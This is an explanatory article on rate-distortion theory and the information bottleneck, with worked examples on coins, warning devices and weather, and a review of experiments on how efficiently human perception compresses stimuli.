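# Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck: how limited systems represent the world relative to their goals

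## Information, compression and goals: the basic concepts

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe something within an allowed amount of error. The information bottleneck, a later and related method, replaces the error limit with a requirement that the description be informative about a second variable. Both bear on what a system should keep when it cannot store everything about the world, and whether that depends on its goal. The system could be a phone, an eye or a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights).

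Shannon (1948) pointed out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, that specifying a continuously varying quantity exactly requires infinitely many binary digits, because it can take infinitely many values. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and anything with finite means can record a temperature or a distance only to within some tolerance, which somebody or something has to set.

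The JPEG image format shows how this works in practice. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as 64 numbers. Each number gives the strength of one pattern, from a flat average over the whole block to the finest ripple it can hold. Almost nothing is lost up to this point. The encoder then divides each number by a step size from a table and rounds the result, and the rounding discards detail. In a sample table on a Stanford University page about the algorithm, the steps run from 3 for the coarsest pattern to 31 for the finest. With these steps, a strength of 14 for the coarsest pattern becomes 14/3, rounds to 5 and is decoded as 15, while the same strength for the finest pattern becomes 14/31, rounds to 0 and is lost.

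Such a table expresses priorities as numbers. It suits human viewers, who tend to notice a wrong brightness across a patch of sky sooner than a missing ripple within it. An investigator trying to identify a fabric from its weave would need a different table, because the standard one would keep some detail that doesn't help and discard some that does.

### Entropy and mutual information

Bits measure how much information a description keeps. Entropy, H(X), measures how uncertain the value of a variable X is before anyone observes it. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.469 bits, because its tosses are mostly predictable. The entropy of a variable with two outcomes, with probabilities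 p and 1 − p, is called the binary entropy and written h(p), so h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.1) ≈ 0.469.

Entropy also sets the limit of lossless compression. A long record of the biased coin can be compressed to about 0.469 bits per toss, but no further, without losing any of the results. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only structure over stretches of up to about eight letters, so by his estimate the structure of the language determines about half of a text.

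Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another. It equals the uncertainty about X before seeing Z minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a clerk notes each toss of a fair coin and writes down the wrong face one time in ten. Before reading the note, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss. Afterwards, h(0.1) = 0.469 bits remain, so the note carries 0.531 bits about the toss.

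If a second clerk, who never sees the coin, copies the first clerk's notes with the same error rate, the copy is wrong 18% of the time (either clerk may slip, and two slips cancel). It carries only 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits about the toss. This illustrates the data-processing inequality: no operation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. An appendix to Shannon's 1948 paper contains an early version. If a system forms a representation Z from its input X, then Z cannot be more informative about any third variable Y than X is, or more informative about Y than it is about X. In symbols, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

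The rate of a representation is I(X;Z), the information it keeps about its input. Rate differs from the size or variety of the representation. The first clerk's notes have an entropy of one bit per toss, since heads and tails appear in them equally often, but their rate is 0.531 bits per toss. The clerk's mistakes account for the rest of the entropy. This difference matters when researchers measure the rate of a noisy nerve cell or a large network, because both can take up many distinct states that have little to do with the input.

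However, rate alone does not determine whether a representation is good. For example, two people might bet on X, the roll of a fair die, one on whether it is odd or even and the other on whether it is at least five.

| What the representation keeps | Rate (bits) | Information about odd or even (bits) | Information about five or six (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact roll | 2.585 | 1 | 0.918 |
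| Only whether it is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only whether it is a five or a six | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |

Each short note gives one bettor all the information they need and the other none. A third of the odd rolls and a third of the even rolls are fives or sixes, so knowing whether a roll is odd or even doesn't help predict whether it is a five or six. Which note is the better summary therefore depends on the bet.

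### Two ways to state what matters

Shannon's 1948 paper begins by setting meaning aside. Messages often refer to things in the world, but all that matters to the engineer is that each message is one of a set of possible messages. The final part of the paper still needs some notion of what the recipient cares about, because with a continuous source the recipient must accept errors, and some errors are worse than others. Shannon therefore introduced a function that measures how bad it is to receive one thing when the sender sent another. He then defined the rate of a source, for a required quality, as the lowest rate of any system that achieves that quality. *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959) developed the idea for sources that produce letters from a finite alphabet, using a table of how bad it is to reproduce letter i as letter j.

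In current terms, the cost function is the loss function, the average cost is the distortion, D, and the smallest rate that keeps the distortion to D or less is the rate-distortion function, R(D). A fair coin is the simplest case. Reproducing its tosses perfectly takes 1 bit per toss, but fewer bits are enough if the user accepts some errors. Cover and Thomas (1991) prove in *Elements of Information Theory*, a standard textbook, that for a coin with probability p of heads the minimum is h(p) − h(D) bits per toss, as long as D is no larger than the smaller of p and 1 − p. For a fair coin and 10% errors, this is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, or about 531 bits for a thousand tosses. Recording 800 of those tosses and guessing the other 200 would also get about 100 wrong, but would take 800 bits.

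The writer and reader agree beforehand on a list of roughly 2⁵³¹ sequences, each a thousand tosses long. The writer then sends the number of a listed sequence that differs from the real one in about 100 places, which takes about 531 bits. The list is too long to use in practice, and strictly the rate is a limit for ever longer sequences, but no scheme can go below it with the same proportion of errors. The first clerk's notes have the same rate because the best code produces errors with the same statistics as the clerk's.

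Rate-distortion theory takes the loss function as given, but its results depend heavily on which one is chosen. Shannon's own examples included the average squared error, the average absolute error and, for speech, an "intelligibility" criterion that counts misunderstood words. He observed that the ear and brain implicitly determine a criterion of this last kind, which experiments could in principle recover. Familiar formulas such as squared error can be poor substitutes for it. Cover and Thomas note that a speech waveform and a copy shifted slightly in time differ greatly in squared error but would sound very similar to a listener. Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC explained* describes how MP3 uses psychoacoustics, the study of how people hear, to place the losses where listeners will not notice them. According to the Open University's *Perceptual encoding*, the resulting music files are typically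 a tenth the size of CD files.

Rate-distortion theory needs a loss function specified in advance, but for most natural systems nobody knows enough about the user to write one down. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) began *The information bottleneck method* with this complaint. Picking a loss function arbitrarily means picking arbitrarily which features of the input count. For speech, the right features depend on the structure of the auditory system and even on the sounds a person heard early in life, so writing a correct loss function is infeasible in practice.

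Their alternative was to state the goal by means of a second variable, Y, the relevance variable. Let X be a recording of speech. If Y is the transcript, a good representation keeps the words and drops the voice. If Y is the identity of the speaker, it does roughly the opposite. The problem is then to make the rate I(X;Z) small while keeping the relevant information I(Z;Y) large, which Tishby and colleagues wrote as minimising

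I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where the weight β sets how many bits of rate a bit of relevant information is worth. At β = 0 the best representation lumps every input together, and as β grows it makes finer and finer distinctions. No loss function appears in the formula, although one emerges from the solution.

Rate-distortion theory requires the user to choose a loss function, while the information bottleneck requires the user to choose a relevance variable, Y, and to know how X and Y vary together. For a nerve cell or a language, this means having a hypothesis about what the cell or the language is for. A loss function can penalize one mistake a thousand times as heavily as another, but mutual information does not measure how much a mistake matters. Unless the choice of Y already reflects the difference, a bit that distinguishes a poisonous mushroom from an edible one counts the same as a bit that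 distinguishes two equally common, harmless kinds.

### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

A representation can lose information by omitting it or by replacing it with something false. Of the two records of the thousand coin tosses, the 800-bit one has 200 blanks, and its reader knows where they are. The 531-bit one gives a face for every toss, but about 100 are wrong and the reader can't tell which. If the loss function counts only wrong answers, the two records have equal loss once the reader has guessed at the blanks, so the shorter one is better. If the loss function instead gave false entries a prohibitive penalty and counted each blank as half an error (the average loss from guessing), the minimum for the same distortion would be 0.8 bits per toss, and the record with blanks would be optimal. An efficient representation may therefore contain falsehoods, depending on how the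 loss function treats them.

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the technology researcher David Kriesel documented machines that changed the figures on the pages they copied. Sixes became eights, and on one building plan a room's dimension changed from 21.11 to 14.13 metres, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. Kriesel's explanation, reported in Graham Cluley's *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*, is that the compression method built a dictionary of small image patches and reused one patch in place of a similar one whenever the resulting error was not too high. The method's error measure treated a six and an eight as close enough to swap, although the difference matters to an architect. A cruder method might have left a smudge, which would have prompted the reader to check the original.

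### Agents, rewards and world models

Much of the interest in these theories concerns systems that act, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. The state is everything that is true of the robot and the flat, including the robot's position, its battery charge and where the dust lies. An action is something the robot can do, such as turning left or returning to its charger. A policy is the rule that selects actions based on what the robot has observed. The reward is a number that scores each step, for instance one point per gram of dust collected. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onwards under a given policy, usually with later rewards discounted. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, a reward of 10 that is two steps away contributes 8.1. A world model is a learned predictor of how the environment changes in response to actions. It may be a separate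 component of the system or implicit in the system's behaviour.

These terms correspond fairly directly to the earlier ones. X is what the robot's sensors deliver, Z is the internal state it forms from them, and the natural measure of distortion is the reward it loses by acting on Z instead of X. Encoding the colour of the walls raises the rate without saving any reward, so the optimal representation omits it. The position of the table legs is worth encoding in many bits. If the robot were instead rewarded for touching up scuffed paint, the colour of the walls would be among the first things to keep.

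A system's training objective can differ from the goal of the finished system. The training objective is the signal on which a training procedure optimises the system. After training, the system may pursue something else, or nothing that could properly be called a goal. Suppose the vacuum cleaner trained only in flats where dust gathers along the skirting boards. It might learn to follow skirting boards, and keep following them in a flat where the dust lies in the middle of the room. The training objective was to collect dust, but the behaviour would fit a different goal equally well. "Compressed around its objective" can therefore refer to either the training objective or the finished system's goal. Experimenters usually know the training objective because they chose it, but they have to infer the goal from behaviour.

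### Two claims to test

The first claim to test is that real systems (people, nerve cells, languages, trained networks) compress near the optimum, meaning that their rate and distortion, or their rate and relevant information, lie close to the best attainable curve. The theory makes this claim precise but also easy to confirm by accident, because for almost any mapping from X to Z, one can construct after the fact a loss function under which that mapping is optimal. Finding that a system is near-optimal is therefore informative only if the loss function or relevance variable has some independent justification, and if systems that nobody would expect to be efficient fall clearly short of the curve.

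The second claim is that the objectives of capable AI agents will shape their world models, which will be detailed where detail affects success and coarse or even false elsewhere. Neither claim implies the other. An agent might waste half of its capacity and still ignore irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. Another might compress efficiently but keep a broad picture of the world because nearly everything is relevant to its objective, as may be true of a language model that learns to predict text of every kind. R(D) is also only the minimum information a system must keep to do well, so a system with spare capacity can keep more. The second claim therefore needs the further premise that something prevents or discourages the agent from keeping extra information, whether a memory limit, noise in its components or a pressure that arises in training.

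## What the theory proves about the best use of limited capacity

Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck both treat representation as an optimisation over the mapping p(z|x), the probability that a system forms the representation z when it receives the input x. An ordinary code, which maps each input to a single representation, is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Both theories give the form of the best mapping, which small examples can illustrate.

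### The rate-distortion function and its solution

Let d(x,z) be the loss from relying on z when the input is x. The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Z) over all mappings p(z|x) whose average loss is at most D.

The probabilities of the inputs, p(x), are given, as the loss function is. The usual method replaces the limit on loss with a price, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier, and minimises

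I(X;Z) + s × (average loss)

where s is the amount of information that one unit of loss is worth. A low s leads to a cheap and careless code, a high s to an accurate and expensive one. Raising s from zero traces out the whole curve R(D), and the slope of the curve at each point is −s. The curve gets steeper as D shrinks, so each further cut in the loss costs more bits than the one before.

Tishby and colleagues restate the classical solution, which in the present notation is

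p(z|x) = p(z) · exp(−s·d(x,z)) / N(x).

The factor p(z) is how often the system uses z across all inputs. It appears because common representations add little to the rate, just as a note that reads the same nearly every day gives little information about any particular day. Because of the factor exp(−s·d(x,z)), each extra unit of loss divides the probability by the same amount. This exponential shape also leads to a prediction about how people generalise between similar things, which psychologists have tested. Dividing by N(x), the sum of the numerators over all z, makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1.

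The clerk who records tosses of a fair coin and errs one time in ten fits this formula. Heads and tails appear equally often in the notes, so p(z) is ½ for each. If a wrong entry has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the ratio of wrong to right entries is exp(−s), which is 1/9 when s is about 2.2. Multiplying s by 1.443 converts it from natural-log units to bits, giving about 3.2 bits per unit of loss. Cutting the clerk's errors from 10% to 9% of tosses therefore takes about 0.03 more bits per toss.

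Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, read the formula as a base distribution, p(z), tilted towards representations with low loss, which connects it to ordinary inference. If the loss is −log p(x|z), which is large when the input x is unlikely given z, the optimal mapping is p(z)·p(x|z)^s / N(x). At s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. When s is below 1, the mapping gives the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does.

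### Computing the optimum, and answers that are usually wrong

The formula does not settle the answer by itself, because p(z) depends on the very mapping that it helps to define. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972, gets round the circularity by alternating between the two:

1. Choose a value of s and guess how often the code will use each z, giving every z some positive probability.
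2. Compute p(z|x) for every input from the formula.
3. Average p(z|x) over the inputs to get a new p(z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 each minimise the same quantity while holding the other step's result fixed, so neither can increase it, and the process always converges to the true minimum. Repeating it for many values of s gives the rate-distortion curve.

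A warning device answers "danger" or "safe", and one situation in ten is dangerous. The penalty is 10 for a missed danger and 1 for a false alarm. These penalties form a small example of the kind of table Shannon used in 1959. If the device has no information about the situation, it must give the same answer every time. Always answering "safe" gives an average penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and always answering "danger" gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The better constant answer is therefore "danger", even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

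At s = 0.3, the algorithm starts from a guess that half of the answers are "danger". Its first pass labels 95% of the dangers and 43% of the safe situations "danger", which makes up 47.8% of all answers. The next pass lowers this share to 45.9%, and it eventually settles at 33.9%. The table gives the optimum for several values of s.

| s | Rate (bits) | Average cost | Dangers missed | Safe situations called dangerous | Alarms that are false |
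|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.70 | 25% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.117 | 0.34 | 9% | 28% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.06 | 0.02% | 6% | 37% |
| no limit | 0.469 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most alarms are false until the device has about half of the 0.469 bits it needs to be perfect. As the device gets more information, the share of dangers it misses rises before it falls. With no information, it misses nothing because it always sounds the alarm. The best use of a little information is to stay quiet in some situations, which causes a few misses.

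How far this amounts to a false picture of the world depends on whether "danger" is a belief or an instruction to take cover. Taking cover at a 10% risk is sensible for anyone facing these losses. A device that could report a probability would correctly report 10%. The falsehood arises because the device is allowed only two answers, both unqualified, and the loss function scores them by their consequences. Tishby and colleagues point out that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best use of a given list of representations but does not choose the list.

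### Dividing capacity among several features

Most systems have to describe several things at once, so they must divide their bits among them. The best division is known exactly for Gaussian quantities (those that follow the bell curve). For a single Gaussian number with variance σ² and squared error as the loss, R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit cuts the average squared error to a quarter.

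Suppose a system encodes four independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, and its loss function multiplies their squared errors by 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. Using b bits for a feature with weight w leaves a weighted error of w/4^b. The gain from a little more capacity is proportional to the weighted error that remains, so the next fraction of a bit should go to the feature with the most weighted error left. This lowers the largest weighted errors to a common value θ. Each feature therefore receives ½ log₂(w/θ) bits if its weight is above θ, and none otherwise. At θ = 1, the four features receive 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits.

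| θ | Bits for weight 16 | Bits for weight 4 | Bits for weight 1 | Bits for weight 0.25 | Total bits | Total weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |

Engineers call this reverse water-filling. The weights are like posts of different heights standing in water of depth θ. The submerged part of each post is the error that the code leaves, and a post entirely under water gets no bits.

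Optimal capacity thus increases with relevance, but only logarithmically. Quadrupling a feature's weight adds one bit, however many bits it already had. Dividing 3 bits in proportion to the weights would give the first feature 2.26 bits, the second 0.56 and the others very little, for a total error of 3.59 instead of the optimal 3.25. Equal shares would raise the error to 7.51. The table also shows that the representation depends more on the goal when capacity is scarce. With 3 bits, half of the features get none, whereas with 10 bits every feature gets some, and one that matters 64 times as much as another gets only four times as many bits.

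The same rule applies when features differ in variance, which works exactly like weight. The optimal code can therefore drop a feature either because errors about it matter little or because it hardly ever changes. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) gives the reason: components that vary more have a bigger effect on the total error. When features are correlated, the optimal code first re-expresses them as independent combinations. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) explains how this turns correlations into differences in variance, to which the rule then applies. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026) derives the same condition for a field whose regions have different statistics. At the optimum, accepting slightly more error saves the same rate in every region,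 because otherwise shifting some error from one region to another would lower the total rate.

Cut-offs like this occur in working systems. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies the rule to a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes. In one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a budget of one bit per coordinate, the method gave the least variable groups zero bits and kept only about 768 of 1,024 coordinates. The calculation counts errors in every coordinate equally, so it allocates bits by how much each coordinate varies, regardless of what the coordinate is for.

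The system may also need to represent something it cannot observe directly, such as the true position of an object behind a noisy sensor reading. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) treats a Gaussian observation that depends linearly on a hidden state. Under a condition that lets the problem split into independent parts, the solution is again a form of water-filling, with a weighted water level for each part. The information bottleneck addresses the more general problem of compressing an observation while preserving information about something unobserved.

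### Replacing the loss function with a relevance variable

The bottleneck's expression, I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y), has a loss function hidden inside it. To bring it out one needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL[p ‖ q] = the sum over outcomes of p log(p/q),

which is the average number of extra bits that someone pays for recording outcomes that have probabilities p with a code designed for probabilities q. It is zero when p and q agree and grows as q becomes a worse guide.

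Every input x supports a prediction about Y, namely p(y|x), and every representation z supports one too, p(y|z). Because the system forms Z from X alone, the relevant information lost on the way is exactly the average divergence between the two predictions:

I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = the average of D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)].

The quantity I(X;Y) does not depend on the mapping. Minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) is therefore the same as minimising I(X;Z) plus β times this average divergence, which has the form of the rate-distortion problem with β in place of s. Tishby and colleagues arrived at the divergence by differentiating the original expression, and stressed that they had not assumed it anywhere. The solution consists of three equations that have to hold together:

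p(z|x) = p(z) · exp(−β D_KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / N(x)

p(z) = the sum over x of p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = the sum over x of p(y|x) p(x|z)

The first two equations are the rate-distortion solution with the divergence as the loss. The third sets the prediction for each representation z to the average of the predictions of the inputs assigned to it. The loss for assigning an input to z therefore depends on which other inputs the code assigns there, so the loss function changes as the code changes. An algorithm can cycle through the three equations as Blahut–Arimoto cycles through two, but it can converge to a code that is better than similar codes without being the best overall. Tishby and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges but left open whether it converges to the best solution.

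For example, suppose that four kinds of sky are equally common, and that rain (Y = 1) follows them with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Identifying the sky exactly takes 2 bits and gives 0.325 bits of information about rain. Merging the two wetter skies into one group and the two drier ones into another takes only 1 bit and gives 0.278 bits, or 86% as much, because rain follows the groups with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Pairing the 0.9 sky with the 0.3 sky and the 0.7 sky with the 0.1 sky also takes 1 bit but gives only 0.029 bits, and pairing 0.9 with 0.1 and 0.7 with 0.3 gives none. Merging skies with similar chances of rain works better because it keeps the divergences small. Putting a 0.9 sky in the 0.8 group loses 0.053 bits, while putting it in the 0.2 group would lose 1.65 bits.

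Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe a task that the bottleneck solves exactly. An encoder compresses a long sequence of X values. A decoder then outputs a probability distribution for each Y and is penalized by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest rate that achieves a given average penalty is the solution to the bottleneck problem. The decoder minimizes its average penalty by outputting p(y|z), so the optimal representation can be vague but its forecasts are right on average. For the merged wet skies, the decoder outputs an 80% chance of rain, and it rains 80% of the time.

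The warning device shows that the bottleneck does not account for the cost of a mistake. Let X be whether the situation is dangerous, and let Y equal X. Then I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z) for every code, so every code lies on the information bottleneck bound. A code that misses no dangers and one that misses most of them are equally good by this measure if their rates are the same.

### Sufficient statistics and thresholds

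When β grows without limit, the system keeps all the information about Y and compresses only the rest. Statisticians call the result a minimal sufficient statistic. A function of the data is sufficient for Y if it keeps all the information the data contain about Y, and a sufficient function is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient function. For example, the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. Recording the count takes at most log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits, while recording the full sequence can take up to 1,000.

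Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe the limit as a rule that merges two inputs exactly when they give the same p(y|x). None of the four skies can merge, because all four probabilities differ, so keeping full information about rain takes the full 2 bits. Compressing without losing any relevant information requires inputs that are exactly interchangeable. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that a sufficient statistic usually has to grow with the amount of data, except for a special class of distributions. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement by tolerating some loss and letting the mapping be random.

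Shalizi and Crutchfield also object to the relaxation. With β = 16, for example, the method gives up 1/16 of a bit of prediction for each bit of rate it saves. They call both this linear exchange and the value of β "*ad hoc* choices". They consider the method suitable for practical data compression, but for describing the causal structure of a natural process they prefer the rule that merges only inputs with identical consequences.

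Between the extremes, the best code changes at definite points. For the four skies the solution runs as follows.

| β | Best code | Rate (bits) | Relevant information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | Ignore the sky | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Two groups; the 0.9 sky joins the wet group 89% of the time, the 0.7 sky 74% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Two groups; the same figures are 99% and 93% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
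| 10 | Two groups with almost no mixing | 0.98 | 0.276 |
| no limit | Four separate skies | 2 | 0.325 |

The system ignores the sky until β passes 2.5, because no code for this problem gives more than 0.4 bits about rain per bit of rate, and a code improves the objective only if β times that ratio exceeds 1. The system distinguishes the 0.9 sky from the 0.7 sky only when β reaches about 16. Between these two values, random assignment is useful. At a rate of 0.33 bits, the best mapping gives 0.12 bits about rain, while using the strict two-group code on a third of the days and recording nothing on the rest gives 0.09.

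Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied the first threshold in general in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. The threshold is never below 1. It is exactly 1 when the input fully determines the label, and noise raises it. They trained neural networks on an approximate form of the bottleneck to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy stayed at chance until β reached 3.25, then rose sharply. With very noisy labels the threshold could be near 500. They found that its value depends on whichever group of examples is large, confidently predictable and different from the rest. For a set of small colour photographs with 20% noisy labels, they used that group to estimate a threshold of 1.0483, and the lowest β at which a network beat chance was 1.048.

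Wu and Fischer (2020) proved in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* that each later threshold likewise occurs when it becomes worthwhile to add the strongest link between X and Y that the representation does not already capture. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the predicted thresholds matched the points at which networks began to recognise new classes. For Gaussian variables, if knowing Y leaves a fraction λ of the variance of some combination of inputs unexplained, that combination enters the representation at β = 1/(1 − λ). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot a case with fractions of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for which the thresholds are about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10.

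These steps correspond to the cut-off in the Gaussian allocation. In both theories, an optimal representation can leave out a weakly relevant feature entirely. A feature's absence from a real representation therefore does not show that it is useless for the goal, because it may help too little to justify the bits needed to represent it.

### What the bounds leave out

R(D) is a limit for long sequences. Cover and Thomas open their chapter on the subject with the problem of describing a single Gaussian number in a fixed number of bits. With one bit, the best method is to record the sign and reconstruct the number as 0.80 or −0.80 standard deviations, which gives an average squared error of 0.363 for a variance of 1. At the same rate, the R(D) limit is 0.25, but only codes that handle many numbers together can approach it. They have this advantage even when the numbers are independent. *The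 Transmission Distortion of a Source* (1968) treated the attainable error as a function of block length. An animal deciding whether to run cannot wait for a block of a thousand decisions. A system that falls short of the curve may therefore be doing as well as possible on single cases, and a fair test has to allow for this.

A system can reach the curve on single cases by using the optimal random mapping itself, as the clerk does with the coin. This reduces mutual information but not storage, since the clerk's notes still take up one bit per toss. For a system whose real constraint is memory, the relevant quantity is closer to the entropy of Z than to I(X;Z). Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, study that version of the problem, in which every input has one fixed group and the size of the code is H(Z). They find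 that the standard method, minimising a weighted sum, overlooks many good codes. With the four skies, for example, a code that only singles out the 0.9 sky has an entropy of 0.81 bits and gives 0.172 bits about rain. No fixed grouping of that entropy or less does better, yet no exchange rate between size and relevance selects this code, because either the two-group code or using no code scores higher. An experimenter who compares real systems only with the weighted-sum solutions could wrongly judge a system that uses such a code to be inefficient.

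Bits also don't measure computation, learning difficulty or energy use. Wu and colleagues prove that the learning threshold stays the same under any reversible transformation of the input. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph by one fixed rule preserves the information about what the photographs show, but a person or a network would find the shuffled versions far harder to use. Finding the best code may also be infeasible. Tan and colleagues note that finding the best fixed grouping is, in certain limits, equivalent to a clustering problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that solving the bottleneck problem for complicated distributions "seems impossible (even numerically)", and more so when only samples are available.

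Rate-distortion theory assumes that p(x) is known in advance, and the information bottleneck assumes that p(x,y) is, but a person or an artificial agent has to estimate these distributions from experience. Tishby and colleagues left the question of how to obtain a good enough sample outside the scope of their paper. A learner that does not yet know which features matter has a reason to keep some that an optimal code would drop, but the optimal solution doesn't specify how long to keep them. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from data because the common estimators are biased or erratic, and in deterministic networks it can be meaningless.

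The theory does not supply the goal, and any mapping p(z|x) is optimal for some loss function. If the loss is defined as d(x,z) = −log(p(z|x)/p(z)), the rate-distortion solution with s = 1 is the original mapping. For example, a clerk who writes down the wrong face nine times in ten is an optimal encoder for a loss function that penalizes correct entries. The bottleneck leaves less room for this, because the data determine the divergence once Y is fixed, but Y can be chosen as freely as a loss function. A system that does not know which of many goals it will have to serve has a further problem, since a feature it can drop for one goal may be essential for the next.

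## Experiments on human perception, memory and learning

To test these theories on people, psychologists treat a person as a communication channel. The experimenter chooses the input X, a stimulus such as a tone of a certain loudness. The person's response stands in for the representation Z, which nobody can observe directly. In an identification experiment, the person is given one stimulus at a time from a fixed set and says which one it was. A table called a confusion matrix records how often the person gave each response to each stimulus. The experimenter can calculate the rate I(X;Z) from this table alone, but calculating the distortion also requires a loss function. The experimenter can then compare the person with the best possible channel for the same stimuli.

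Suppose a person has to name eight equally common hues, spaced evenly round a colour circle, and gets 60% right. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two neighbouring hues, the responses carry 1.63 bits about the hue. Under a loss function that assigns a loss of 1 to any wrong answer and 0 to a right one, the minimum information needed to get 60% right is only 0.91 bits, achieved by spreading the errors evenly over the seven other hues. The person therefore seems to waste nearly half of the information. But the same answers can be exactly optimal under a loss function that assigns a small loss to near misses and a very large loss to distant ones.

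*Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) applied the method to visual working memory, the short-term store for things just seen, and to absolute identification, in which people label stimuli that differ along one dimension. Participants in the identification task were told whether each answer was right, which suggests a loss function that treats all errors alike. Under that loss function, they used information inefficiently. Sims then tried a more flexible loss function, in which each stimulus has its own adjustable anchor point, and the optimal channel reproduced the responses almost perfectly. Whether people are efficient in this task therefore depends on which loss function they use, and that can't be determined from their responses alone.

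### The universal law of generalisation

In 1987 the cognitive scientist Roger Shepard proposed a "universal law" of generalisation, which holds that the tendency to treat two stimuli as the same falls exponentially with the distance between them in a psychological space, a map on which similar things lie close together. Shepard explained the law as a result of inference, without assuming any limit on capacity. Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom knows that it belongs to some region of harmful mushrooms on the map but doesn't know how far the region extends. The further away a second mushroom lies, the less likely it is to fall in the same region.

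Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the law from rate-distortion theory instead. Shepard's measure of generalisation between stimuli a and b is

G(a,b) = √[ p(b|a) · p(a|b) / ( p(a|a) · p(b|b) ) ],

where p(b|a) is how often a person responds "b" to stimulus a. If people label a correctly 80% of the time and b 90% of the time, mistake a for b in 10% of trials and b for a in 5%, then G is the square root of 0.005/0.72, or about 0.08. For an optimal channel, each of these probabilities has the exponential form p(z)·exp(−s·d(x,z))/N(x). Every p(z) and every N(x) appears once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, and what remains is

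G(a,b) = exp( −(s/2) · [d(a,b) + d(b,a) − d(a,a) − d(b,b)] ).

If the loss d(a,b) from confusing a with b is the same in both directions and correct answers have zero loss, this reduces to exp(−s·d(a,b)). Generalisation then falls exponentially with the loss. Shepard's law describes generalisation as a function of psychological distance, so it follows only if the loss is proportional to that distance. With a squared-distance loss, the same derivation would give a bell-shaped curve.

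Sims applied the theory to published identification experiments on nine kinds of stimulus: tastes, two-dimensional shapes, patterns of vibration on the skin, the stiffness of objects, loudness, musical timbre, colours, spoken consonants and the lengths of lines. The measured generalisation followed the exponential curve closely, and the model also reproduced the full confusion matrices. Typical errors in both fits were just over 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sims argued from these small errors that the model had not simply forced an exponential curve onto data it fitted badly.

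A larger problem is that Sims estimated the loss function for each experiment from the same confusion matrix that the model then had to reproduce. Since any confusion matrix is optimal for some loss function, the exponential relation holds automatically when the losses come from that function. The closeness of the points to the curve therefore reflects the estimation procedure more than perception.

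In the older Luce–Shepard choice model, which Sims also compared with rate-distortion theory, the probability of responding "b" to a is proportional to the similarity of a and b, multiplied by a general bias towards saying "b". An optimal channel with a symmetric loss function is a model of this type with one extra condition, that the bias equals the frequency with which people actually say "b". Because the choice model doesn't assume optimality, a good fit to confusions doesn't establish that anything has been compressed efficiently.

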